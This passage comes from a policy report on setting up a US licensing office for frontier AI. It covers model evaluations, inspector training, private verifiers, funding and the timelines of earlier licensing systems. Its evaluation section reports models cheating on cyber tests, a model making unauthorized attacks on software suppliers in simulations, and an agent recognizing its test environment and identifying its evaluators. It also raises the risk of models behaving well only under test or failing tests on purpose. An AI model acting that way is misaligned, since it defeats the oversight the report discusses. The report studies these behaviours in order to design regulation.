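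Some evaluators need less access to a model than others, which can reduce the security burden. *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), from the British defense research institute RUSI, sets out a matrix of access types and their risks. An evaluator who only sends questions to a model can work through the developer's servers, but one who holds the weights has to protect them from theft.

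### What evaluators can and cannot measure

Cyber and biology tests are the most developed. In spring 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested models on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a skilled hacker about 20 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attacks from start to finish. In biology and chemistry, the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models had overtaken PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments.

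Such results are good evidence that a model has a skill but weak evidence that it lacks one. The UK institute found in 2026 that letting agents use more computation changed their measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. An office that relied on quick, cheap tests could therefore approve a model that could do much more for an attacker with a bigger budget. The institute warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive," according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A license would have to specify the computing budget behind each score so that developers could compare their results with the office's.

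Cheating distorts scores too. In July the UK institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that finds the flag through a mistake in the test setup gets full marks without performing the intended attack. To catch this, evaluators have to read records of what the agent did, which takes far longer than counting flags.

Tests for loss of control are newer. The UK institute has examined whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and in September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorized attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. Such comparisons could help a licensing office spot a new model that behaves worse than its predecessors. The office still wouldn't know how often the model would do the same in a real company, or at what rate the developer should lose its license. The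 US center is meant to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

The hardest problem is that a model may recognize when it is being tested. In April the UK institute placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated test environment. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. A model that can do this could behave well only during tests, or deliberately fail a test of dangerous skills. Evaluators can remove names and dates from the environment, but they can't easily show that no other clues are left.

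### How quickly tests go out of date

David Slater, whose company Armadin uses AI to attack clients' systems and find their weaknesses, said its agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with some extra training and human help. By late 2025 the company considered those benchmarks useless, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that tests meant to stay difficult for years were reaching their ceiling in months.

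The UK institute measures progress by how long a person would need to do the cyber tasks that models can complete alone. That time has been doubling every few months, and the doubling has sped up. Suppose it doubles every four months, models can now do one-hour tasks, and the hardest task in a test suite takes a person eight hours. Models would be able to do that task after three doublings, or 12 months. If the hardest task took 32 hours instead, they would need only eight more months.

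Longer tasks are also slow to prepare. If five experts each attempt 50 tasks of 32 hours to provide a baseline, they need 8,000 hours in total, or about four years of full-time work for one person. An office could divide this among many people, but few have the expertise. The office would do better to keep a reserve of harder tasks and add them as models improve. Other parts of the procedure, such as the access agreement, code-name system and report template, go out of date more slowly and can be used for several generations of models.

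### Whether a pause would let the procedure mature

Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technology officer, told The New York Times that she lost sleep over how fast the technology moved compared with governments. If developers stopped releasing stronger models for a year, evaluators could finish uplift studies while the results still applied to the best models. Several institutes could test the same model and find out why their scores differed. They could also compare test results with how people misused that model, which is the most important evidence for setting a pass mark.

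A pause would not hold capabilities completely still, though. The UK institute's results on computing budgets imply that an existing model can become more dangerous when users run it with more computing power. Better software tools have a similar effect. Foreign developers could also keep advancing if the pause covered only American companies. The institute estimated in 2026 that two leading Chinese open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

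Evaluators also learn from new models. A weak agent can't expose all the flaws in a test environment that a strong one could exploit, and a test that catches deception in current models may miss it in later ones. After a long pause, the office might be very good at judging older models but overconfident in its ability to judge new ones.

The case for a pause is strongest for setting pass marks for cyber and biology tests, because working tests exist and evaluators mainly lack time to connect scores to harm. A year would probably be enough for a first set of pass marks if the facilities and staff were ready at the start. A year would also give researchers a stable subject for studying models that recognize tests, but they might not find a reliable way to test them. An office could reduce the risk of overconfidence by letting developers resume in small steps and checking after each one whether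 its tests had predicted the new model's abilities.

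## Training and qualifying inspectors

Inspectors check whether a developer has told the regulator the truth about its models, computers and conduct, while evaluators test what a model can do. A team of experienced recruits could probably begin limited AI inspections five to seven months after starting training, or nine to ten months if it needed new Top Secret clearances. Training and qualifying one person to do the whole job alone would take 18 to 24 months.

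### What an AI inspector would do

The job has five main parts:

- Compute records: the inspector compares the developer's job logs with its chip count, its electricity bills and the training runs it reported.
- Tests: the inspector watches the developer run a required evaluation and confirms that the model, settings and computing budget match those in the report.
- Security: the inspector finds out who could copy the model's weights and whether the promised safeguards work.
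- Interviews: the inspector questions engineers and managers about how they made a decision, and takes complaints from staff.
- The safety case: the inspector judges whether the evidence supports the developer's argument that a model is safe enough.

Few people could assess records, tests, security and safety cases all well, so inspectors would work in teams. Much of the work on the first three can follow a checklist, but safety cases differ from model to model, and judging them takes experience.

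The closest existing job is probably inspecting computer security at American nuclear power plants. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026), two inspectors and a contractor spend a week at the plant. The inspectors are supposed to request the first documents 120 days before the visit, and they issue their report within 45 days of it. Following one full inspection therefore takes a trainee more than five months, with only a week on site.

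The NRC had 24 inspectors qualified for this work, eight of them with less than a year's experience. The inspector general considered the program sound but the guidance too vague. Inspectors had recorded 339 deficiencies since 2022. Some plant operators complained that inspectors relied on their own interpretations and judged security controls inconsistently. The inspectors wanted more examples of past decisions.

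An AI inspectorate would start with no past decisions to draw on. It could copy the meeting that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) holds after every cybersecurity inspection, where headquarters and regional staff compare findings and sometimes change them. Such meetings would also be a cheap way to train inspectors, though at the NRC attendance is optional for most inspectors and often low.

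### How long existing inspectors take to qualify

#### Nuclear inspectors

NRC's *Qualification Program for Reactor Inspectors* (2025) gives new inspectors 24 months to qualify. They begin with a basic level, which consists mostly of online courses, reading and visits to a plant with a qualified inspector. NRC's *Basic Level Training and Qualification Journal* (2025) lists 27 study topics and six on-the-job activities. Studying the agency's history and organization should take 11 hours. Most trainees need several months to complete the basic level. They can then carry out small parts of an inspection under close supervision, so the agency gets some useful work from them long before they qualify.

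The next level probably takes up most of the two years. Trainees learn to interview people, trace the causes of a problem and apply the rules in a specialty such as fire protection or cybersecurity. They practice each task until they can do it properly. Finally, a board of at least three people questions the candidate for about two hours, mainly on how to handle realistic situations.

Resident inspectors, who work permanently at one plant, have a newer and more flexible route. NRC's *Resident Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal and Instructions for Completion* (2025) requires only four courses or series of courses. Mentors watch the trainee perform each task and record whether the trainee is ready to do it alone. NRC's *General Overview of the C-17 Resident Inspector Training and Qualification Program* (2025) allows a few weeks for the first phase and several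 months for the second. The trainee then serves an apprenticeship of no set length at a plant.

The final assessment for resident inspectors takes two to three hours, but candidates get their scenarios 30 to 45 days in advance, so the process adds at least a month to qualification. Experienced recruits can qualify faster. Training also takes skilled inspectors away from their own work to mentor recruits, and a new AI agency would have no skilled inspectors.

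NRC recruits usually already have a background in a field such as nuclear engineering, radiation protection or security, and managers can give them credit for earlier work and training. Technical experts who have never qualified as inspectors can join an inspection under a qualified inspector's guidance. In 2021, NRC staff proposed a "partial qualification" that would let some reactor inspectors also inspect spent fuel storage (NRC, 2021). An AI regulator could use similar shortcuts for security auditors or model evaluators, but it would still need a few people who know how to run an inspection.

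Some specialties take longer. Inspectors who check that a plant can account for its nuclear material may need more than two years to qualify, and in 2021 the NRC had no plan for qualifying them faster in an emergency, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Qualification Programs* (2025). Of the 148 people the audit sampled whose jobs required a qualification, 41 were still training for it.

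#### Aviation inspectors

The FAA expects its safety inspectors to know the industry before they start. In a version archived in 2009, the federal *Operating Manual* on hiring standards required at least one year of specialized experience at the next lower grade, plus further qualifications for each type of inspector. Inspectors who help operate aircraft also needed a medical certificate.

New inspectors take introductory courses, then courses in their specialty. Training is usually estimated to take two or three years, much of it spent working under supervision on the job. GAO found that the FAA reviewed individual courses but did not regularly check whether the whole curriculum taught the skills inspectors needed. The agency could therefore miss gaps in training on new technology, and such gaps would be a bigger problem for AI.

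The FAA has also let inspectors work without finishing the required training. An internal FAA investigation looked at 22 inspectors in Long Beach and Seattle whose work could include testing pilots, and found that 16 had not completed the required course. At least 11 of the 16 could not enroll because they weren't certified flight instructors. The Department of Transportation later reported that a 2019 investigation had substantiated a former inspector's complaints about training in this part of the FAA.

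In the southeastern region of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, resident inspectors examined spent fuel storage without the proper qualification. A new AI regulator with a legal deadline for inspections and too few qualified people would be under strong pressure to do the same.

#### International nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. In one account of its training, the IAEA said it had 250 inspectors for more than 900 facilities and described recruits who started their first inspections after "months of training." Recruits first take an introductory course on the agency's inspection system, then learn on real inspections alongside experienced colleagues.

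The IAEA runs the course once a year, so recruits may wait longer for it than they spend on it. One IAEA job notice listed the next intake as starting in February or March 2025. Applications for a later vacancy, IAEA's *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025), closed on June 11, 2025. If the next course began at the same time of year, successful applicants waited at least eight months for their first class.

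The IAEA can keep the initial course fairly short partly because its recruits are already experienced professionals. P3 is a middle grade, and UN organizations normally want at least five years of relevant experience for it. The IAEA also runs a ten-month traineeship for younger people, but it only prepares them to apply for jobs at the agency or with a national regulator.

### Inspectorates built in months

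Three international inspectorates started work much sooner than these training times suggest.

| Inspectorate | Starting point | First inspections | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US On-Site Inspection Agency | President's directive, January 15, 1988 | July 1, 1988 | 5½ months |
| UN and IAEA inspectors in Iraq | Security Council resolution, April 3, 1991 | Mid-May 1991 | 6 weeks |
| Chemical weapons inspectors | 65th ratification, October 31, 1996 | June 1997 | 7 months |

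#### The On-Site Inspection Agency

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The treaty let each side inspect the other's bases, but the US government had no agency to do it. Planning for one began shortly before the signing. Its first 42 staff reported to a large vacant office in Washington on February 8, 1988, according to *Critical Months, Intense Preparations*, an agency history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

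By mid-March the agency had identified 200 inspectors, according to FAS's *Setting Up An Agency*. Most took an initial course taught by treaty negotiators, policy officials and specialists on the Soviet Union, and mock inspections began in April. In June the agency rehearsed a Soviet visit to an American missile depot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Holds a Dry Run for Soviet Inspection of Missile Facilities*. By the end of August, American teams had visited all 130 Soviet sites.

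The agency's director, General Roland Lajoie, knew he wouldn't have time for a full training program, so he chose team leaders whose judgment he trusted and interviewed each one himself. Most had at least 15 years of military service and spoke Russian, so the three and a half months from selection to the first inspection were only the last part of their preparation.

Their task was also narrow. They counted and examined missiles and compared the results with the treaty's lists, but they didn't have to decide whether a missile was safe. According to FAS's *First American Inspections*, Lajoie told his staff the mission was a limited job, carefully defined within a single treaty.

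#### Iraq in 1991

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. It created a special commission to do most of the work and gave the nuclear part to the IAEA. The first nuclear team was in Iraq about six weeks later. The commission borrowed weapons experts from national governments, often for a single mission, and had no time to train them at length.

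Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the nuclear sites that Iraq declared but did not discover its secret weapons program. They were experienced, but their routine work covered mostly declared sites. Similarly, an AI inspector with a good checklist for a developer's registered data centers could miss a training run on computers the developer never registered.

#### Chemical weapons

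The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on April 29, 1997, 180 days after the 65th country ratified it, according to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty. A preparatory commission had been working since 1993 and had recruits in training before then. Of 121 trainees from countries that had joined the treaty, the OPCW appointed 110 as inspectors and four as assistants. The other seven were still finishing the last part of the program.

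Recruiting the next group of inspectors may have taken longer than training them. The OPCW wanted at least 90 more trainees as soon as possible, but a class of 79 didn't begin until January 1998. By 2004, according to the OPCW's *Training of Group C Inspectors* (2004), it could train new inspectors in seven weeks and had experienced colleagues ready to work alongside them.

#### What an AI inspectorate could copy

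An AI regulator could borrow security auditors, model evaluators and nuclear inspectors from other agencies. It could start training them while Congress debated the licensing law, as long as it had money and a draft of the rules. It could limit the first inspections to things inspectors can count or compare, such as chips, logs and the list of people with access to the weights.

Borrowing experienced people works much less well for safety cases, because nobody has long experience of judging whether a frontier model is safe enough to release. Missile inspectors, by contrast, knew what they were looking for, and chemists already understood nerve agents when they joined the OPCW.

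### Security clearances

A US inspector who handles classified information needs a security clearance, and getting one can take longer than the training. In late 2024, excluding the slowest tenth of cases, a new Top Secret clearance through the Defense Department's system took about eight months on average, and a Secret clearance took four to five. Foreign relatives, years spent abroad or complicated finances can add months, and many AI researchers have lived or worked in several countries.

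Only some inspectors need a security clearance. Those who check results against the government's benchmark of cyber capabilities would need one because the benchmark is classified, as would anyone who used intelligence about attempts to steal a model. A developer's compute logs and security plans are usually trade secrets, which a confidentiality agreement and secure storage can protect.

Trainees can study inspection methods and practice on unclassified records while investigators check their backgrounds for security clearances. Agencies can sometimes grant interim access within weeks, and they usually accept a current clearance from another agency. A regulator in a hurry would put people who already hold clearances on its first team and start the paperwork for everyone else the day they accept the job.

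### Private verifiers as a substitute

The government could train fewer inspectors of its own if private firms did some of the work. Under the FRONTIER Act, each of the largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) for continuing assessments. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the IVO could see unredacted records at any time. It could hire subcontractors for specialized parts of an assessment but would remain responsible for the whole assessment. For example, a firm of security auditors could bring in biologists instead of training its own.

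Private firms already employ auditors and evaluators and can pay more than the government. But an IVO can't start until the government has written a licensing rule and approved the IVO. Even with a draft ready, an urgent rule would probably take nine to twelve months. A government team that began training on the day the law passed could be at work before then. Using IVOs would reduce the number of inspectors the government needs, but it probably wouldn't make the first inspection happen sooner.

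For decades, the FAA has authorized private individuals and companies, known as designees, to test designs and confirm on its behalf that they meet the rules. At large manufacturers, many designees are the company's own employees. The FAA relies on them because it could not hire enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, and because designees often know the aircraft better than FAA staff do.

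#### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, but key FAA officials did not fully understand the change. By then the FAA had handed Boeing most of the work of checking that the aircraft met the rules.

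The Boeing employees who did this work for the FAA also depended on the company for their careers. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. The FAA's own experts were not involved closely enough to catch what Boeing's experts had missed or failed to pass on.

Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it inside a company, and managers who interfere with them can face penalties. The FAA must also review new safety-critical features itself until it has checked the assumptions behind them. Supporters of delegation can fairly argue that these reforms address the main failures without requiring the FAA to do all the work itself, but an expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing's arrangements still left room for retaliation against employees who raised concerns.

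An IVO would be more independent than Boeing's designees because its staff would work for a separate company. But the developer would still choose and pay it, and an IVO might have only a handful of potential customers, so losing one over a harsh report could eliminate a large share of its income. To address this, the bill calls for an annual GAO report on the market for IVOs and their independence from the AI industry. The report would alert Congress to a problem but wouldn't stop a developer from replacing a strict verifier with a lenient one. A regulator could reduce that risk by assigning verifiers or by requiring its approval before a developer could dismiss one.

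The rule on new safety-critical features matters most for AI, where many of a regulator's concerns are new. Private verifiers could take over routine checks of compute records and security, but a government can train inspectors for that work fairly quickly. The government would still need its own people to judge new dangers and safety cases, and they take the longest to train.

### An estimate for the first AI inspectors

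The estimate below starts on the recruits' first day at work, so it leaves out the time needed to hire them.

| Stage | Experienced team, limited inspections | One person, the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| Courses and study | 1–2 months | 4–6 months |
| Supervised practice | 3–4 months | 12–16 months |
| Final examination | 1 month | 2 months |
| Total | 5–7 months | 18–24 months |
| Total with a new Top Secret clearance | 9–10 months | 18–24 months |

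The shorter estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Recruits have at least five years' experience in computer security, auditing, model evaluation or inspection, and each team combines these skills.
- Inspectors have a usable checklist on the first day, and the final rules don't change it much.
- The first inspections cover compute records, security and the conduct of tests. Specialists elsewhere in the agency judge the safety case.
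- Developers let trainees in for practice, either voluntarily or because the law already requires it.
- Borrowed nuclear or aviation inspectors teach the course and sit on the examining board with AI evaluators.

The time allowed for courses is close to the seven weeks the OPCW needed in 2004. The practice period allows for two complete inspections, one after the other. If the team spends 30 days studying documents, a week on site and two weeks writing the report, each inspection takes about seven weeks, and both take about three and a half months. This schedule is much faster than the NRC's routine, so the developer would have to produce its records quickly. For a team that needs new clearances, the table adds one or two months of classified practice and examination to the eight-month wait.

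The longer estimate is based on the NRC's 24-month limit, with some credit for earlier experience. It is less certain because no government has yet qualified anyone to judge safety cases for frontier models. Recent graduates would probably need at least the full 24 months.

The assumption about the checklist is the most likely to be wrong. Trainees can't practice deciding whether a developer has broken a rule until the rule is finished. If a team finished its courses in month two but had to wait until month twelve for a rule, it would still need to complete its practice and examination, and would not be ready until month sixteen or seventeen.

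A pause would give inspectors time to train without a queue of new models waiting for approval. However, developers would not be starting large training runs, so trainees could not practice inspecting a live frontier run until the pause ended. In the meantime, they could reconstruct old runs from stored logs and check that chips were not being used for forbidden work.

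## Funding the regulator through appropriations and fees

A regulator can't train inspectors until it can pay them, and a licensing law provides money only if Congress writes funding into it. If Congress leaves the money to the ordinary budget process, the regulator could easily wait a year to hire anyone. Fees on developers could pay for the system later, but in past cases the first payments came between a few months and two and a half years after the law passed.

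### The budget year

The US government's fiscal year runs from October 1 to September 30 and is named for the year in which it ends. The president sends Congress a budget request in February, and Congress is supposed to pass twelve appropriations acts before October 1. It last passed all of them on time in 1996.

A law that sets up a program often authorizes an amount for it, such as $100 million a year. The agency can't spend anything until Congress appropriates the money, usually in one of twelve yearly acts written by separate committees. Officials who spend or commit money without an appropriation violate the Antideficiency Act and can face criminal charges. Congress gives around $500 billion a year to programs whose authorizations have expired, so it could fund an AI regulator even if no law authorized an amount for it, though the regulator's supporters would have a harder time arguing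 for a particular sum.

When the annual appropriations acts are late, Congress passes a continuing resolution, which keeps agencies running at roughly last year's rate. The resolution usually bars them from starting activities that weren't funded the year before, because a stopgap is not supposed to settle disputes over new programs. Congress can add an exception, called an anomaly, but only if someone requests it and no one influential objects.

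### A law signed in March

Suppose the president signs a licensing law on March 1, 2027, Congress provides no supplemental money, and the next budget is five months late.

1. In March 2027, agencies are already spending their 2027 money, which includes nothing for the regulator. The president's request for 2028 went to Congress in February and probably left it out too.
2. On October 1, seven months after the signing, fiscal 2028 begins under a continuing resolution. The regulator is a new activity, so it gets nothing.
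3. On March 1, 2028, Congress passes the yearly act with money for the regulator. Twelve months have gone by.
4. The White House budget office has up to 30 days to release the money, which takes the total to 13 months.
5. The government takes about 100 days on average to hire someone, so the first recruits arrive in July 2028, more than 16 months after the law.

An experienced team would then need another five to seven months of training before starting limited inspections in about month 21 to 23.

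Appropriations are normally five months late. The Commerce Department's 2024 spending act became law on March 9, 2024. Congress passed no regular act for 2025 and instead extended the old funding for the whole year. The 2026 act followed in January 2026, after a 43-day government shutdown. A regulator created just after the March 2024 act could have waited 22 months for its first regular appropriation.

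In the meantime, the department could do some work by borrowing staff from other offices and, after telling the appropriations committees, moving small sums between programs. An existing office would have an advantage because a continuing resolution lets it keep paying its current staff.

### How a user fee starts

A user fee on the regulated companies usually takes four steps to set up.

First, Congress passes a statute that sets who pays and what the fee may cover. The statute also has to let the agency keep the money, because federal receipts otherwise go into the Treasury's general fund. Next, the agency estimates its costs and divides them among the companies in a fee rule, normally after public comment. Congress can skip this step by writing the amounts or a formula into the statute. For many fees, Congress then has to permit the agency, in the yearly spending act, to collect and spend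 a stated amount. Finally, the agency bills the companies and waits for payment.

An agency can't collect fees until its employees have written the fee rule and sent the bills, so every fee system needs money from another source to pay those employees at the start.

| Fee | Law | Start of fees | Money before then |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug applications | October 1992 | July 1993, after 8 months | The FDA's ordinary budget |
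| US tobacco | June 2009 | Within months | The FDA's ordinary budget, repaid from fees |
| Full cost recovery at the NRC | November 1990 | Fee rule in July 1991, after 8 months | Yearly appropriations |
| UK online safety | October 2023 | First charging year from April 2026, after 29 months | Radio spectrum license fees |

The drug fees show how much delay the third step can add. The 1992 law itself set the first year's application fee at $100,000, so the FDA didn't have to write a rule. But the agency could collect only what a spending act allowed, and Congress had already passed that year's act. The FDA had to wait until July 1993 for a supplemental act.

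Congress avoided most of these delays with tobacco. The 2009 law fixed the total fees for each year and divided them among manufacturers and importers by market share, using an existing government formula. It also let the FDA spend other funds on tobacco regulation until it had collected two quarters of fees. Money was then no longer the constraint, and by the end of fiscal 2012, according to GAO, the FDA had spent less than half of the $1.1 billion it had collected, partly because hiring took so long.

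Congress appropriates the NRC's budget, and the agency repays most of it with fees from reactor owners and other license holders. A 1990 law raised the share it had to recover from 45% to about 100%. The NRC wrote a new fee rule in eight months, but it had charged fees for years and had experienced staff. Companies sued, and in 1993 a court told the agency to justify parts of the rule better but left the rule in force. Because the NRC had its appropriation, it could keep paying inspectors during the lawsuit.

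The slowest case is Ofcom, the British communications regulator, which enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act left the details of the fees for later, so officials had to define which revenue counted and choose a threshold, eventually £250 million a year worldwide. Ofcom had been preparing since 2020, before the Act passed, and the government funded this work by letting it keep some of the money it collected for radio spectrum licenses. Official auditors estimated in 2023 that the work would cost £169 million by spring 2025. Online companies have to repay the early costs through extra fees. A US agency would need a statute to borrow from another industry's fees this way, but Congress could instead provide a Treasury loan.

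### What the AI bills provide

The June draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from fiscal 2027 through 2029. The money would have stayed available until the center spent it. The Commerce Secretary could have hired technical experts outside the usual civil service rules and paid them up to the vice president's salary, which is a little under $300,000.

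The June draft also let the center charge large developers and licensed verifiers for nearly all of the cost of carrying out the law. The fees would have gone into a separate Treasury account, and the center could have spent them without further permission from Congress. The need for that permission held up the drug fees. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld a similar arrangement, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding from the Federal Reserve.

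The June draft's timetable was weaker than the powers it granted. The center's director would have had to set the fees through notice-and-comment rulemaking, but the department had 60 days to establish the center and another three months to appoint the director. If the director then needed nine to 12 months for an urgent rule, the fees would have started 14 to 17 months after enactment. The whole section, including the power to charge fees, would have expired three years after enactment, so the center could have collected fees for less than two years. If Congress had passed the law in March 2027 and the budget was late, as in the example above, the $100 million authorized for 2027 would have gone unused.

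The July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives includes fees, but they would cover only the cost of registering large developers, not the new official's other work. The fees would start no earlier than a year after enactment, and the clause has no provision letting the department keep them. The bill also authorizes no appropriation for the official's office.

The sponsors may intend to find the money elsewhere, and Trahan's proposed November revisions could still change the funding. The bill would require less public money than a government licensing office, because the largest developers would hire the verifiers themselves. But the government would still have to pay someone to license the verifiers before they could start work.

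Even the June draft's $100 million would be a large increase. For fiscal 2024, Congress let the National Institute of Standards and Technology spend up to $10 million on CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. The UK's AI Security Institute, which doesn't issue licenses, has had about £66 million a year, or very roughly $90 million. If a US office employed 200 people at $250,000 each, including benefits and overhead, its staff would cost $50 million, leaving $50 million for computing, secure facilities and outside experts.

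### What developers would pay

If five developers split $100 million a year equally, each would pay $20 million a year. Over three years, each would pay $60 million, only 0.6% of the $10 billion in three-year AI spending that puts a developer in the FRONTIER Act's top tier. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending $20 million on compute and infrastructure about every four and a half hours.

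Equal shares would be much harder on smaller companies. The next tier down starts at $1 billion in AI spending and $50 million in revenue, also over three years. At the bottom of that tier, $60 million in fees would be 6% of a developer's AI spending and more than its revenue. If the fee were 0.6% of spending for everyone, that developer would pay $2 million a year. The statute should set a formula like this, since companies will otherwise fight over it in the fee rule. Basing the fee on spending would give developers a reason to classify costs as something other than AI, so the regulator would need the right to see their accounts.

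### An industry-funded body and the influence of payers

In July 2026, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body funded by the industry. Such a body could start work as soon as companies paid, without waiting for a budget or a fee rule, and it could offer salaries closer to what AI researchers earn in industry. Congress would still have to give the body, or an agency that used its findings, the power to refuse a license.

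A regulator that depends on a few companies for its income may avoid offending them. If five companies paid equal shares, any one of them could remove a fifth of the budget by withholding its payment. Compulsory fees don't entirely solve this. Congress has to renew the FDA's drug fees every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates performance goals, including review deadlines, with the industry. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before their deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA officials disputed the data. If the finding is right, the harm came from the deadlines that companies obtained in return for their fees. A frontier developer that paid for its own review would have similar reasons to demand a quick decision.

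The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American listed companies, has better protected funding. Congress created it in July 2002 after the Enron scandal. Listed companies and other issuers have to pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its members and approves its budget and fee each year. The board started with an advance from the Treasury and began charging fees about a year after the law passed. So many companies pay that no single one matters much to the budget. An AI body couldn't have that advantage while there are so few frontier developers.

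The AI bills contain some safeguards. The June draft capped fees at the center's costs, so the center couldn't profit from having more to regulate. FRONTIER forbids large developers from tying their compliance auditors' pay to the results. Congress could go further by fixing the regulator's total income for five years and requiring developers to pay in advance, whatever the regulator decided about their models. It could also appropriate enough to cover the core staff, so the office could survive a dispute over fees.

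### Delays set by the calendar and by Congress

| How Congress provides the money | Time from law to usable money |
|---|---|
| Appropriation in the licensing law | Up to 1 month |
| Yearly budget on time, law signed in March | 7–8 months |
| Yearly budget five months late, law signed in March | 12–13 months |
| Fee set in the statute | A few months to 8 months |
| Fee set by an urgent rule, draft ready | 10–14 months |

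The fiscal year starts on a fixed date, and publishing a fee rule, reading the comments and sending out bills takes a fixed amount of time. Congress can avoid both delays by appropriating money in the licensing law itself, as it did in 2010 with $1 billion to administer the Affordable Care Act. It can also pass a supplemental appropriations act or add an exception to a continuing resolution.

Appropriations committees dislike funding a regulator outside the yearly budget process because they lose control of the spending, and the regulator's opponents would rather contest its budget every year. Congress can still cut such funding. In 2025 it lowered the maximum that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could draw from the Federal Reserve by almost half.

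Under the fastest reliable design, the licensing law would provide two years of start-up money, set a fee formula and let the regulator spend the fees. At $100 million a year, the start-up money would total $200 million. Developers could repay it later, as online companies in Britain have to do for their regulator. Without the start-up money, a 12-month pause that began on the day of the March signing would end about four months before the regulator's first recruits arrived.

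## Time from statute to first license in earlier licensing systems

In seven earlier licensing systems, the first license came between nine months and almost six years after the law, with a median of four years. These totals help check the estimates for single tasks because they include delays that planners rarely allow for, such as reviewers who misunderstand their own standards.

### Seven licensing laws

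Each case involves a new national license for a hazardous or novel technology, with known dates for the statute and the first license. These criteria exclude China's filing system for generative AI, which rests on agency rules instead of a new statute.

| License | Statute | Main rules | First license | Months from statute to license |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK fertility clinics and embryo research | November 1, 1990 | August 29, 1991 | August 1, 1991 (provisional) | 9 |
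| US dangerous pathogens | June 12, 2002 | December 13, 2002 (interim) | By November 12, 2003 | 17 |
| US nuclear power | August 30, 1954 | January 1956 | August 1957 | 36 |
| US tobacco products | June 22, 2009 | October 2021 | June 25, 2013 | 48 |
| US commercial space launch | October 30, 1984 | February 1986 (interim) | March 1989 (first launch) | 53 |
| UK spaceports | March 15, 2018 | July 29, 2021 | November 16, 2022 | 56 |
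| US chemical plant security | October 4, 2006 | April 9, 2007 (interim) | September 2012 | 71 |

Some of these dates are debatable. British clinics had provisional licenses from August 1991, but the regulator had up to another year to decide their applications. The figure for space measures the time to the first licensed launch, so the license came somewhat sooner. Chemical security fits the rule least well, because the government approves a plant's security plan and the plant can keep operating while it waits.

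For nuclear power, the table uses the first license for a power reactor. General Electric's small Vallecitos plant in California held Power Reactor License No. 1, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Friday Nuclear Matinee*, and started its reactor in August 1957. But the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then regulated reactors, had licensed a research reactor at Pennsylvania State University by August 1955, according to the NRC. That was within a year of the 1954 law and before the AEC finished its main reactor rules.

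The median is still 48 months if the nuclear figure is measured to the research reactor or the British figure to the end of the provisional year. Leaving out any one case gives a median between 42 and 51 months.

The median time from statute to main rules was 16 months, close to the 17 to 23 months estimated for an urgent AI licensing rule written from scratch. The pathogen and chemical rules took only six months. Congress had told both agencies to issue interim final rules within about that time. The FRONTIER Act would set a similar deadline of 180 days but would also require notice and comment. Both agencies took much longer than the two to three months estimated for an interim AI rule with a draft ready.

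In the five systems where the main rules came before the first license, the license followed 11 to 65 months later, with a median of 19 months. After the rules were finished, agencies still had to prepare reviewers, and applicants had to produce material for them to review.

### British fertility clinics

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 required a license to create human embryos outside the body, to store eggs or sperm, or to treat women with donated eggs or sperm. The provision that created the regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), took effect six days after the Act became law, and licensing began in August 1991.

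Much of the preparation was done before the Act. After an official committee recommended statutory licensing in 1984, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body in March 1985. It took applications from clinics and research projects and normally visited them before deciding, according to AIM25's *Joint Medical Research Council and RCOG Voluntary Licensing Authority*. A minister told Parliament that the body had licensed 50 treatment centers by 1991 (Hansard, 1991).

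The government also chose the HFEA's leaders before the bill had passed. In July 1990, the health secretary announced that a chairman and deputy chairman had provisionally accepted their posts (Hansard).

On June 19, 1991, HFEA's *Chair's letter* (1991) gave clinics six weeks to apply for a license. The authority said it couldn't consider every application at once, so clinics that applied in time could carry on "as if they were licensed" for up to a year. Those that missed the deadline had to stop.

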